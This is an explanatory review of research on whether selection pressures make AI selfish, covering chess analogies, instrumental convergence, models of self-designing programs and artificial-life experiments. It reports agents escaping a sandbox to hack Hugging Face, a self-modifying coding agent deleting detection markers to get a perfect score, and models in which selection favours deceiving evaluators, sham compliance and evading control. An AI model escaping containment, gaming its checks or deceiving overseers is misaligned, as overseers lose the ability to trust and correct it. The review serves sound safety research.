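Müller and colleagues argue that breeding AI for intelligence makes it harder to control. Boudry replies that programmers have selected chess computers for greater ability for decades, and that these computers now far outperform the best human players but have not become harder to control. He concludes that a desire for dominance or self-preservation doesn't automatically come with intelligence. Someone would have to program it, or it would have to arise through thousands of generations of blind selection. *The Selfish Machine*, an essay on the same argument, describes this as the assumption that intelligence and survival are separate in AI, so intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

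The chess example shows that more ability need not mean less control. But as a chess program improves, it only gets better at choosing moves, and no chess move can copy the program or stop its operator from closing it.

A general agent differs from a chess program because people want it to act outside a closed game. They may ask it to find security flaws in computers, write software or persuade customers. The same skills could help it copy itself or avoid shutdown. Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, describe a trade-off between usefulness and controllability, which doesn't apply to chess programs but might apply to an agent used to find security flaws. Boudry and Friederich themselves call a chess program's goal "myopic" and "circumscribed" and note that the program has no conception of what it is. They expect future AI to lack these limits, so chess programs are a poor guide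 to how it will behave.

An agent that could escape might still have no reason to. Boudry argues that computer programs have narrow goals that depend on the context, and that a language model does nothing until someone gives it a task. Evolved creatures, by contrast, have drives that persist from one situation to another, including a deep impulse towards self-preservation.

The main reply to this view is the instrumental convergence argument, which does not depend on evolution. According to this argument, an agent with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't achieve the goal once someone has switched it off. Boudry and Friederich leave this argument outside the scope of their paper. In the Quillette essay *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry objects that it rests on contested assumptions about how thought and motivation are connected. Chess programs can't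 settle the matter, because they don't model the possibility of being switched off.

A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* cited a case from July 2026 in which agents running on OpenAI models broke out of a sandbox and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reader argued that AI can act against people's wishes without malice if it is very skilled at pursuing its task. This incident is better evidence than chess about whether people can control general agents, and it counts against Boudry's picture of systems that do little unless asked. It is not evidence that blind selection made the agents selfish, since people developed the models and started the agents.

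### Danger without selfishness

AI bred by people could be dangerous without being selfish in Boudry and Friederich's sense. For example, a weapon that obeys its army could kill many people without any interest in its own survival. Ramsey and Tao (2026) titled their paper *Selfishness is not the reason evolutionary AI is dangerous*.

Sycophantic chatbots are a less dramatic example. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* dismisses the fear that AI will want to enslave or exterminate people, but warns that chatbots can confirm unrealistic beliefs and make them more extreme. It reports that some users have become paranoid, developed psychosis or killed themselves after chatbots encouraged their thinking. The harm comes from the eagerness to please that selection for usefulness produces, so more domestication of the same kind would make it worse.

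Leaving selfishness out of the argument weakens both sides. Hendrycks could no longer predict that the most influential agents will be selfish, although competition could still spread harmful traits that buyers overlook or even like. Boudry and Friederich could be right that markets don't breed power-hungry AI, but this would rule out only one kind of danger. They acknowledge this when they warn against equating "domesticated" with "safe".

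## The view that AI will design its successors instead of mutating at random

Hendrycks and Boudry disagree mainly about who or what chooses the AI systems that get copied. A third view concerns where new variants come from. Its holders expect AI systems to do more and more of the design of later AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement because each improved system helps make the next improvement. Variation would then be directed, because systems would propose changes they expected to work.

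Two mathematical models from 2026 describe such evolution. Harris asks whether a population of self-designing programs gets better over time. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, ask how much faster a population adapts when its members can learn and search for improvements, and what happens if they search for the wrong thing. They present their comparison as quantifying the rapid change that Farmer and Belin forecast in 1991.

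Both papers are preprints, released before peer review. Harris used chatbots to help with the mathematics, as did Lo and Zhao, and all three take responsibility for their results. Both papers include full proofs, which other mathematicians can check. It is harder to judge whether the assumptions fit real AI systems, because neither paper tests its equations against data from such systems.

### A tree of programs

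In Harris's model, every program that could come to exist is a node in an infinite tree. The root is the first program, and each program's branches lead to the programs it might design. Each program has one parent and no branch leads back to an earlier program, so even an exact copy of an old program counts as a new one. Harris uses a tree because self-design would mostly run in one direction. Mutation in DNA, by contrast, is roughly reversible, since one random change can undo another.

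Two quantities drive the model. The fitness of program n, written f_n, is the amount of computing its successors receive for each unit that the program itself runs on. People set this number. The design kernel, Q_mn, is the share of that computing that goes to one particular successor, m. The programs determine this share by what they choose to design, and people do not control it. If y_n(t) is the amount of computing that runs program n in generation t, then

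y_m(t+1) = Σ_n Q_mn f_n y_n(t)

For example, a program with a fitness of 3 running on one unit of computing power passes on three units. If it gives two-thirds to one design and a third to another, the first starts with two units and the second with one. Real computing power cannot multiply like this forever, so Harris's conclusions concern each program's share of the total. Fitness in this model is both assigned and realised, because the score people give a program determines how much it reproduces.

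A program's own fitness says little about its long-run success, which depends on what its descendants design. Harris therefore defines the lineage exponent, the average factor by which a program's whole line of descendants grows per generation over the long run. If Z_n(s) is the total size of the line s generations after it starts with one unit of program n, the exponent is

g_n = lim Z_n(s)^(1/s) as s → ∞

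Suppose program A has a fitness of 3 but designs only successors with a fitness of 1, while program B has a fitness of 1 and designs successors with a fitness of 2. If each starts with one unit, A's line grows to three units after one generation and stays at that size. B's line has one unit after the first generation, two after the second and four after the third, when it overtakes A's. After ten generations it has 512 units, over 99 per cent of the total. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B.

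A descendant's exponent can never exceed its ancestor's, because the descendant's line is part of the ancestor's line. Harris illustrates this with a tree in which the first program has a fitness of 1 and every program has two possible successors, one slightly fitter and one slightly less fit. The difference is 0.5 in the first generation and halves in each generation after that. A program reached by a step up and then a step down has a fitness of 1.25. This is better than the original, but its descendants can never exceed 1.5, while a line that always takes the better branch approaches 2. The 1.25 program's share of the population therefore dwindles to nothing, because selection in this model favours programs whose descendants can become very fit over programs that are fit themselves.

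The exponent does not always exist. If fitness alternates between 1 and 2 in blocks of generations that lengthen fast enough, the latest block always outweighs all the earlier ones, so the average never converges. Harris handles such cases by using the highest and lowest values to which the average keeps returning.

### When fitness rises

Fisher's theorem guarantees rising average fitness only if offspring inherit their parents' fitness. A program that designs its successor can break this condition by designing a worse one. The simplest case is a tree with a single branch, where each program has one possible successor. If the first program has a fitness of 4 and each successor is half as fit as its designer, average fitness falls from 4 to 2, then 1, then 0.5. Selection can't stop the decline because each generation has only one kind of program.

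If every program keeps a copy of itself as well as designing something new, this guarantees only a low minimum growth factor. Under a version of this condition that Harris calls η-preservation, at least a fraction η of each program's offspring must be as fit as the program itself. The long-run growth factor is then at least η times f*, the highest fitness that any program on the tree can reach or approach. If η is 0.1 in the halving example, the guaranteed growth factor is 0.4. Average fitness does settle at 0.4 there if the copies are ordinary programs, because each copy in turn gives nine-tenths of its computing to a worse design.

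The stricter locking condition, η-locking, requires at least a fraction η of every program's offspring to be locked copies, which have the same fitness as the original and produce only further copies of themselves. Harris proves that if f* is finite and positive, then under η-locking average fitness converges to f* and almost the whole population ends up with fitness close to f*.

In the halving example with locked copies, a tenth of the first program's offspring permanently keep a fitness of 4. Average fitness still falls at first, from 4 to 2.2 and then 1.6, because most of the computing goes to worse designs. By the third generation, the locked copies have multiplied enough to bring the average back to 2.2, and it then rises to 3.4 and 3.8 as it approaches 4.

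The proof compares growth rates. Suppose η is 0.1, f* is 2 and the threshold is 1.9. Locked programs above the threshold multiply by more than 1.9 per generation, while programs below it multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above the threshold have a fitness of at most 2, but at least a tenth of their offspring are locked, so the unlocked ones multiply by at most 1.8. The locked programs above 1.9 therefore take over. The same argument works for any threshold between 1.8 and 2, however close to 2.

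Locking also stops random mutation from lowering fitness, because a locked copy never changes. However, almost the whole population ends up locked, so nearly all the programs stop redesigning themselves and only make copies. A laboratory could do something similar by freezing every version and continuing to run the frozen ones alongside their successors. It would have to ensure that no version could delete or alter its frozen predecessors.

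The result also needs fitness to have an upper limit. Without one, Harris describes a line of programs whose fitness rises so quickly that each new one outgrows all the locked copies made before it. Average fitness can then become enormous even if most of each program's other offspring fail completely and up to nearly 1 − η of the population, 90 per cent in the example, has a fitness of zero. People who expect AI to improve itself without limit are describing this unbounded case, for which the model gives the weakest guarantees. Harris proves that average fitness in this case reaches arbitrarily high values, but he does not know whether it can keep falling back to low ones.

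### Evaluators who can be deceived

Rising fitness helps people only if fitness measures something they want. Harris calls a program's value to people its utility, and lets programs of the same fitness differ in utility. If average utility changes smoothly with fitness and has no extreme values, then under locking it converges to its value at the highest fitness, which could still be bad. The guarantee also fails if one bad program can cause a catastrophe, because only "almost all" programs become fit.

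To study deception, Harris models a program's fitness as the sum of f_C, the computing it earns through real capability, and f_D, the computing it earns by deceiving the people who judge it. He assumes that the two parts evolve independently, so a deceptive program is as likely as an honest one to design a capable successor. With locking and bounded fitness, total fitness converges to its maximum, which requires both parts to reach theirs. The population therefore becomes as capable and as deceptive as the tree allows.

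Suppose capability can raise a program's fitness by up to 3 and deception by up to 1. The fittest honest program then has a fitness of 3, while an equally capable deceiver can have a fitness of 4. At those values, the ratio of copies of the honest program to copies of the deceiver falls by a quarter each generation, and after ten generations it is about 6 per cent of its original value. This happens even though the evaluators want capable programs and control all the computing resources, because they cannot tell whether a program succeeded through capability or deception.

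Deception does well here because it adds to fitness by assumption. If evaluators caught deceivers often enough that deception reduced the computing a program received on average, honest programs would have the highest f_D and the same theorem would predict honesty. The two parts of fitness also might not both reach their maximum if effort spent on deception left less for capability. The theorem shows what happens when evaluations reward deception, but people would have to measure whether their own evaluations do.

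Harris suggests replacing human judgement with automated, objective tests. Programs might still exploit flaws in the tests to score well without doing what the testers wanted, but selection would no longer favour deceiving people in particular. This protection is limited, because a program that breaks a safety rule only outside tests would pass an automated test as easily as one judged by people.

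The model is very simple, as Harris says. Programs do not communicate, form coalitions or change their design strategy in response to their rivals, and programs and people do not respond to each other. Each program has one parent, so programs cannot merge or borrow code from each other, although developers already merge AI models. Each program's fitness is also a fixed number, so a locked copy stays equally fit for ever, whereas a real program for filling in tax forms would become less fit when the tax law changed.

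### The growth that bad behaviour costs

Lo and Zhao begin with such a change in the environment. In their model, each individual chooses action a or b. In each generation, either a works for everyone, with probability p, or b does. Individuals that chose the working action leave m offspring, and the rest leave none. Members of a lineage inherit the same probability, f, of choosing a.

As with AI systems that help people only some of the time, a lineage does better by mixing two behaviours, a and b, than by always choosing one. If a works 80 per cent of the time and b works the rest of the time, a lineage that always chooses a dies out the first time b works, and its chance of lasting twenty generations is about 1 per cent. A lineage grows fastest over the long run when the fraction of its members choosing a (f) equals the probability that a works (p), which here means four members in five.

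Lo and Zhao call the growth lost through any other behaviour growth regret. It has the formula

R_p(f) = p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p and f, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. It also gives the long-run loss of a gambler who bets according to the wrong odds.

If p is 0.8 and a lineage divides its members equally, so that f is 0.5, the first term is 0.8 × ln(1.6), or 0.376, and the second is 0.2 × ln(0.4), or −0.183. The regret is about 0.19 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Each generation, the lineage typically shrinks by about 18 per cent relative to one with the best behaviour, so after ten generations it is about 15 per cent as large. Moving f halfway to the optimum, to 0.65, cuts the regret to 0.05. Near the optimum, regret varies roughly with the square of the error, so small errors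 reduce growth very little.

### Selection, learning and search

Lo and Zhao then change p once, permanently, and compare three ways a population could catch up. At the start, a small share of the population already has the new best behaviour by luck, and the rest still has the old one.

Under Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage. The population improves only because the well-adapted lineage outgrows the badly adapted one. Under Lamarckian evolution, members of the badly adapted lineage also learn and pass on what they learn. In each generation, learning closes a fixed fraction λ of the gap between their behaviour and the best behaviour. Agent-directed evolution adds a search before the learning. The lineage produces n variants of its behaviour, each of which closes a random part of the gap, up to a maximum fraction ρ. An external evaluator picks the variant closest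 to the best behaviour, and the lineage starts learning from that variant.

The paper's example changes p from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 starts with the new best behaviour, λ is 0.1 and ρ is 0.5. Lo and Zhao simulated 200,000 histories and counted the generations until regret fell to 1 per cent of its starting value. In the table, Δ is the regret of the old behaviour in the new environment (0.081 in this example), and G is the average gain from search.

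| Type of evolution | How the old lineage changes | Long-run rate at which regret falls | Generations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It does not | 2Δ = 0.16 | 145 |
| Lamarckian | Learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) = 0.21 | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | Search, then learning | −2 ln(1 − λ) + 2G = 0.82 | 6.2 |

The Darwinian and Lamarckian rates are fairly close, but the Darwinian population takes more than six times as long, mostly because its well-adapted lineage starts out rare and needs about 114 generations to become common. After that, cutting regret from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent takes the Darwinian population about 15 generations and the Lamarckian about 11. If a tenth of the Darwinian population had started with the right behaviour, it would have taken about 60 generations in total, by a rough calculation from the same equations. If none had, it would never adapt, whereas the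 other two populations could still reach the optimum by learning.

Learning does not always win. Lo and Zhao prove that agent-directed evolution has the highest long-run rate, followed by Lamarckian and then Darwinian evolution, if

λ > 1 − e^(−Δ)

The right-hand side is the share of growth that a lineage typically loses per generation by keeping the old behaviour. Learning therefore has to close a larger share of the gap in each generation than the share of growth the lineage loses because of the gap. In the simulation this threshold was about 8 per cent, but it would be about 18 per cent if the best behaviour moved from 0.5 to 0.8, because selection works faster after a bigger change. The order of the average times is also certain only when the target is strict enough.

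Below the threshold, learning can slow a population down. With λ at 0.01, the Lamarckian population takes 223 generations to reach the 1 per cent mark, compared with 145 without learning. The slow learners improve just enough to keep the well-adapted lineage from outgrowing them, so they stay in the population longer while still behaving badly.

The ranking is weaker evidence for the speed of self-designing AI than it appears from the numbers. Lo and Zhao assume that every step of learning and every variant moves towards the best behaviour, and that the evaluator can tell which variant is closest to it. They also leave out mutation, so the Darwinian population can only spread behaviour that it already has. The simulation therefore compares lineages that reliably improve with lineages that cannot change, rather than design with random mutation. A designer whose proposals were often harmful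 would do worse, and a Darwinian population with new mutations might do better, though blind mutation becomes inefficient when many things have to change at once.

### The gain from more variants

In this model, producing more variants always speeds up adaptation, but each additional variant helps less. In the easiest case, a single variant can close almost the whole gap (ρ = 1), and the average gain G from n variants is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. One hundred variants give a gain of about 5.2 and 10,000 give about 9.8, so a hundredfold increase in variants less than doubles the gain. On harder problems, the gain has a ceiling. When a variant can close at most half the gap, one variant gives a gain of 0.31 and ten give 0.61, but the gain never exceeds 0.69, however many variants are produced. In the simulation, going from one variant to five cut the time from 6.2 generations to 4.1, while going to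 twenty cut it only to about 3.7.

An agent that optimises only for speed would still make as many variants as its resources allowed. Lo and Zhao compare this with OpenAI's use of roughly 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. OpenAI said in September 2026 that the agents had reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours. An agent that also takes resource use into account would stop much earlier. If each variant uses 5 per cent of the resources of a round of learning and λ is 0.1, the best choice is nine variants on the easiest problems, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. When ρ is only 0.005, the best choice is not to search at all.

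In agent-directed evolution, the agent decides only how many variants to make. Its learning ability, the reach of its variants and its evaluator stay the same across generations. Recursive self-improvement is supposed to also make systems better at improving themselves, but Lo and Zhao leave that feedback to future work. Harris's tree allows it, since a program may design successors that are better designers, but his model does not predict how often this would happen.

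### The wrong target

So far, the evaluator's target has been the best behaviour. Lo and Zhao next suppose that the target is wrong because a test or benchmark fails to capture what the developers intended. Search and learning then both move the lineage towards the wrong target.

The lineage provably reaches the wrong target exactly as fast as it would have reached the right one, and more variants get it there sooner. By the evaluator's measure, the lineage improves steadily and its remaining error shrinks to zero, but its true regret settles at the regret of the wrong target.

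In the earlier case, the best behaviour is 0.8 and the lineage starts at 0.5 with a regret of 0.19. If the evaluator's target is 0.7, search lowers regret to 0.026, where it stays. If the target is 0.3, regret rises to 0.53, so the lineage would have done better not to search. In both cases the evaluator would report success. Lo and Zhao cite a real example of a high score without the intended behaviour from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of coding agents that rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that its developers used to detect made-up reports of tool use.

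Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that had the right behaviour from the start outgrows the misguided one. The smaller the error, the slower the correction. With a target of 0.7, the population's regret halves about every 13 generations in the long run. With a target of 0.79, it takes more than 1,000 generations to halve, although an error this small reduces growth very little.

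This correction works only if some lineage already has the right behaviour and is not guided by the faulty evaluator. If every developer trained on the same flawed benchmark, such a lineage might not exist. In the model, selection would then have no correct behaviour to spread.

Selection on real outcomes is a safeguard only when those outcomes reward what people value. In the equations, the best behaviour is the one that makes a lineage grow fastest. Lo and Zhao use it to represent what developers intend, but in a market the two can differ. Suppose people want a behaviour of 0.7 and 0.8 sells best. The equations are the same, but the evaluator is now right about what people want, and selection gradually replaces the systems they want.

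### Who or what evaluates

Both papers warn that a flawed evaluation can steer self-improving systems in the wrong direction, but they give the evaluator different roles. Harris's evaluators determine how much each program reproduces. If they reward deception, deception spreads, and nothing else in the model can reverse it. Lo and Zhao's evaluator only chooses among variants within a lineage, while the environment determines which lineages grow, which makes recovery from a flawed evaluation possible.

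Real AI development has elements of both. A company's tests might decide which version of an agent it releases, and customers then decide whether the company outsells its rivals. If customers notice faults that the tests miss, their choices can provide the correction in Lo and Zhao's model. If the same deception fools testers and customers, the situation is closer to Harris's, because no independent judgement remains.

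Neither model explains how people come to judge well or badly. In a companion paper, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao let people's judgement evolve too. In their model, people penalise AI systems they judge to be self-serving, but their judgement is imperfect. Weak penalties leave self-serving behaviour advantageous, while very strong ones favour systems that only appear compliant or that evade control. Real compliance does best only when penalties are between these extremes. Judging AI systems carefully also takes effort, and some of the benefits go to people who make none. When everyone shares the benefits equally, selection in the model favours people who leave the judging to others.

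## Whether selection without a set objective leads anywhere

A population under selection can cycle forever, or end up with all its members worse off, even while the fitter types spread at every moment, as Darwin's theory predicts. Hendrycks, Boudry and Harris, however, all expect selection to take AI in some direction, whether towards selfishness, obedience or skilful deception.

### When average fitness rises

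The replicator equation describes a large population under selection alone, without mutation or drift:

dx_i/dt = x_i (f_i − f̄)

Here x_i is type i's share of the population, f_i is its fitness (the rate at which it multiplies), and f̄ is the average fitness. A type gains share if its fitness is above average and loses share if it is below. The right-hand side is the selection term of the Price equation, with membership of type i as the trait.

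Average fitness can change because the shares change or because the types' own fitness changes. Adding the two effects gives

df̄/dt = Var(f) + E(df/dt)

The first term, which comes from the change in shares, can only raise average fitness. The other term, the average change in the fitness of the types, can be negative because a type's fitness may depend on its neighbours.

If each type's fitness is constant, the second term is zero and average fitness climbs, as in Fisher's theorem.

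Average fitness also climbs when types affect each other but both sides gain equally from every meeting. Suppose two agents that both use an old protocol for exchanging data gain 1 each, two that both use a new protocol gain 2 each, and a mismatched pair gains nothing. If 80 per cent use the old protocol, they gain 0.8 on average, while users of the new one gain 0.4. The old protocol therefore takes over, and average fitness rises from 0.72 to 1, which is a lower peak than the 2 it would reach if every agent used the new protocol.

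### Going round in circles

In many competitions, one side's gain is the other's loss. Suppose three types of trading program beat one another in a cycle, like the moves in rock-paper-scissors. A win adds 1 to a program's growth rate, a loss subtracts 1 and a draw changes nothing. Half the programs are rock, a quarter are paper and a quarter are scissors.

| Type | Share | Wins against | Loses to | Fitness |
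|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0.50 | scissors (0.25) | paper (0.25) | 0 |
| Paper | 0.25 | rock (0.50) | scissors (0.25) | +0.25 |
| Scissors | 0.25 | paper (0.25) | rock (0.50) | −0.25 |

Paper grows and scissors shrinks. Average fitness stays at zero because every win is another program's loss. The variance in fitness is 0.031, so selection pushes the average up, but the types' fitness falls at the same rate because, as paper becomes more common, rock does worse and paper has fewer programs to beat.

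Rock then declines, which lets scissors recover at paper's expense, and eventually rock returns. Under the replicator equation, the product of the three shares never changes, so the population keeps returning to its starting point and each share swings between 0.19 and 0.50. In a finite population, chance would eventually eliminate one type. If rock died out, scissors would beat paper and take over, and average fitness would still be zero.

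An observer who saw only part of the cycle might conclude that paper was the better design, because each takeover looks like progress when one compares the winner with the type it just replaced.

### Getting worse

In a prisoner's dilemma, selection has a clear direction, but it lowers average fitness. Two agents meet, and each cooperates or defects. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing.

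In a population with 90 per cent cooperators, a cooperator earns 2.7 on average (0.9 × 3) and a defector earns 4.6 (0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1). The population's average is 2.89. Defectors earn more whatever the mix, so they spread, and everyone meets fewer cooperators.

If each agent's payoff is the number of copies it leaves, the cooperators' share falls from 90 per cent to 84, 75, 63 and 48 per cent over the next four generations, and the average payoff falls from 2.89 to 2.21. After eight generations, fewer than 1 per cent of the agents cooperate and the average payoff is 1.02, close to the 1 that defectors earn from each other. Selection favoured the defectors in every generation because they earned more than the cooperators, but they ended up earning much less than the cooperators had at the start.

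Cooperation can survive if agents meet repeatedly or can refuse to deal with known defectors, but the replicator equation contains nothing that protects it. The equation also leaves out mutation, so only experiments can show whether evolution without an objective keeps producing new and more complicated things.

### Programs that evolved parasites

Tierra was an early attempt to let programs evolve without a fitness function. Ray (1991) argued in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* that programs cannot "invent their own fitness functions" if a programmer decides which ones to copy. He therefore wrote a program that copied itself and released it into a simulated computer.

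This ancestor was 80 instructions long. It found its own beginning and end, calculated its length, reserved a block of memory and copied itself there, one instruction at a time. The memory held 60,000 instructions, so about 375 copies soon filled four-fifths of it. From then on, a routine called the reaper deleted programs to make room, generally the oldest first, but programs that made errors moved up the queue.

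Ray introduced mutations by occasionally flipping a bit in memory or in a new copy. To make programs less likely to break when mutated, he limited their language to 32 instructions and had them locate code by searching for matching patterns instead of using exact addresses.

Parasites appeared within the first few million instructions of a run. One mutation changed the marker for the start of the ancestor's copying routine into the marker for the end of the program. The mutant so measured its length as 45 instructions and produced offspring without the copying routine. The offspring could not reproduce alone, but Tierra allowed programs to run code in their neighbours' memory, so they used the copying routines of nearby hosts.

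Some 79-instruction programs then evolved resistance to the parasites, and some parasites evolved ways around it. Other programs, called "hyper-parasites", exploited the parasites. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying code, the code kept control and made the parasite copy the hyper-parasite from then on. Hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction. The hyper-parasites' descendants evolved to reproduce only in groups, which cheaters then invaded.

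Ray designed none of these relationships, but he wrote the ancestor and the language, and he set the mutation rates and the rule that let programs run each other's code. That rule made this form of parasitism possible. The reaper also applied a mild test of quality by moving faulty programs towards deletion. The way Tierra shared out processing time determined whether selection favoured short or long programs. Equal shares favoured short ones because they needed fewer steps to copy themselves.

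According to the University of Delaware's Messenger, the smallest program to evolve had 22 instructions and reproduced almost six times as fast as the ancestor. Much larger programs also appeared, including one of over 23,000 instructions, but they soon died out. Many of the programs became simpler even as the relationships between programs grew more complicated.

*Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) reports that Tierra and similar systems all struggle to keep producing novelty. It also reports that innovation appeared to slow in PolyWorld, an artificial world whose agents had evolved to forage and flock.

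### Self-copying programs from random code

Ray started with a program that could already reproduce. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) asked in *Computational Life* whether such programs could arise from random code. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each a random string of 64 bytes. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, including ones that moved, changed or copied bytes.

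In each round, the simulation paired programs at random, joined each pair into one string, ran it and cut it in half again. Since code and data shared the same string, a program could overwrite itself or its partner. The simulation did not score the programs, and their number never changed.

Self-copying programs took over in 40 per cent of 1,000 runs within 16,000 rounds. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues detected a takeover by compressing the soup, because a file full of copies compresses much better than random bytes. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation as with it. Only three of 1,000 runs had a takeover in the first 128 rounds, although a hand-written self-copier took over in 22 per cent of runs in the same time. The researchers concluded that self-copiers arose mostly because programs modified themselves and each other, not because of random starting code or mutation.

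A follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper has weakened this conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, built a detector that recognises a self-copying program when it first appears, before it has spread. They could then compare the soup with a simple search through random strings:

| Method | Programs tested before the first self-copier, on average |
|---|---|
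| Programs interacting in the soup | 5,000,000 |
| Random strings, all byte values equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random strings, half of the bytes instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The soup did better than uniform random sampling, but much worse than random sampling from a better mix of bytes. Even when Knierim and colleagues changed only one byte in 200 at each step, mutation with the best mix needed 1.9 million tests. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose the mix knowing which bytes a self-copier would need. The value 64, for example, helps because it is the distance between the start of one program and the start of its partner. Still, the comparison shows that interaction between programs was not an especially powerful way to find the first self-copier.

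A self-copier can spread only by overwriting other programs, so it could never take over a collection of strings that mutated separately without interacting. The first replicator could arise by chance. Selection between replicators began afterwards, once programs had offspring that resembled them.

Whether self-copying programs took over without a set goal depended partly on the programming language. In one version of Forth, a single byte could copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every soup within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the team could write was 60 bytes long. They later designed a variant in which a 25-byte self-copier was possible, but random soups in both SUBLEQ and the variant remained random after billions of executions.

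Evolution sometimes continued after the first takeover. In a soup that ran the instructions of the Z80, a real computer chip, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues saw one group of self-copiers spread and form several coexisting variants. These variants were then replaced by programs that used the chip's more efficient instructions for copying blocks of memory. The new programs did nothing much more complicated than copying, and the paper leaves open how much complexity such systems can produce.

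### Neural networks without a reward

Most AI systems are neural networks, not short strings of code. Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues at Harvard's Kempner Institute let populations of over 60,000 small neural networks evolve in a simulated world (*The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*, 2025). Each network controlled an agent that moved around a grid looking for water, energy and "biomass", the material agents were made of. An agent that had collected enough could produce a child, which received a copy of its parent's weights with a little random noise added to each.

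The agents had no reward and did not learn during their lifetimes. The project's leader, Aaron Walsman, told John (2026) in *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?* that an agent changes only through mutation. Agents soon died if they ran out of water or energy or if others attacked them, and the survivors eventually died of old age.

On one map, a beach separated the sea from dry land. Agents without a sense of direction sometimes wandered ashore, could not find their way back and died, leaving their biomass on land. In one typical run, so much biomass built up there that the sea could no longer support the population, and the last agent died after about 185,000 steps. The agents reproduced and mutated throughout the run, but selection did not keep them from running out of biomass.

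The researchers also gave agents a compass. In another typical run, some agents had evolved by step 150,000 to walk inland, eat the biomass and return to the water. By step 200,000 they had cleared the beach. Agents with a compass evolved this behaviour in every beach run on maps of 256 by 256 squares or larger, while populations in smaller worlds were more likely to die out. Walsman explained that an early accident is less likely to wipe out a larger population, so useful behaviour has more time to establish itself.

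The shape of the land also affected whether agents evolved the inland trips. Agents with a compass evolved them in all four runs on an island, where walking straight east or west always leads back to water. Around a lake, where no such simple rule works, they did so in only two of four runs, and the other two populations died out.

In a different experiment, which did not reward foraging or accurate attacks, agents that could see nearby squares spent more time eating and less time moving than blind ones. They also attacked less often, but about three in four of their attacks killed another agent.

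Bejjani and colleagues had, however, built in the compass, the eyes and an attack action, so only the use of these abilities had to evolve. They also set the rules for food, death and inheritance. The networks had a fixed number of weights and no memory, which limited how complicated their behaviour could become. Once the beach population had learned to exploit the land, it changed little for the remaining 1.8 million steps. Walsman hopes that larger worlds will produce something like a bird or an octopus, but says nobody yet knows what that would take.

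*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes similar experiments in Atari games and robot simulations, also with survival and reproduction in place of the usual rewards. The existing games and simulations again provided much of the structure, including the available actions and their consequences.

### Rewarding novelty instead of progress

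Lehman and Stanley tried to get continual invention more directly. Their method, novelty search, scores a candidate by how much its behaviour differs from what the search has already found:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μ_i)

Here μ₁ to μ_k are the k earlier or current candidates whose behaviour is closest to that of candidate x, and dist is the difference between two behaviours. If the three nearest neighbours are 2, 4 and 6 units away, x scores the average, 4. The program copies and mutates the high scorers and keeps an archive of the most novel behaviours.

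This is an assigned fitness function, but it doesn't specify a target behaviour. A behaviour scores well when it is new and badly once many candidates share it. As in rock-paper-scissors, success depends on what others do, but the archive makes it harder for the search to return to behaviours it has already found.

Lehman and Stanley tested the method on simulated robots in a maze with dead ends close to the goal. An ordinary fitness function rewarded robots for finishing near the goal, which drew the population into the dead ends. Novelty search rewarded them for finishing somewhere new. It solved the harder maze in 39 of 40 runs, compared with three for the ordinary fitness function and four when parents were chosen at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) describes a later test with a still more deceptive maze, in which novelty search succeeded in 48 of 100 runs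 and the goal-based search in none.

These results show that pursuing a goal can be a poor way to reach it, but the search was still guided, because Lehman and Stanley decided which differences counted. They compared only the robots' final positions, so taking a new route to the same place earned no reward. When they instead counted robots as different only if their distances from the goal differed, the method solved the maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

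Novelty search's success also depended partly on the maze's walls. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls, robots could keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside. Novelty search then solved the maze in only five of 100 runs, hardly better than the ordinary method, which solved it in two.

*Agent Spaces* (2021) points out that choosing a measure of behaviour because it leads to the best agents brings back the objective that novelty search was supposed to abandon.

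Lehman and Stanley expected novelty search to increase complexity because the number of simple behaviors is limited. But in an easier maze that both methods could solve, the successful networks from novelty search were simpler, with an average of about 25 connections compared with 67 for the goal-directed method. An enclosed maze also has a limited number of distinguishable stopping places, so novelty based on where a run ends must eventually run out.

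### A market for arithmetic

None of these experiments used the language models that companies now sell. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) put such models in a simulated market where competition determined which ones survived. They wanted to give a concrete example in a debate that had relied mostly on abstract arguments.

Each market had 20 agents. They all ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent had to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936), and the numbers changed each round.

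An agent began with 1,000 units of currency and received 100 for any answer, right or wrong. In the accuracy market, it paid a fine of 500 for a wrong answer. In the token market, it paid no fine, but it paid 1 unit for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. AI companies commonly charge by the token.

Agents whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace each one, the experiment picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". The weights never changed, so only the prompts were inherited and mutated.

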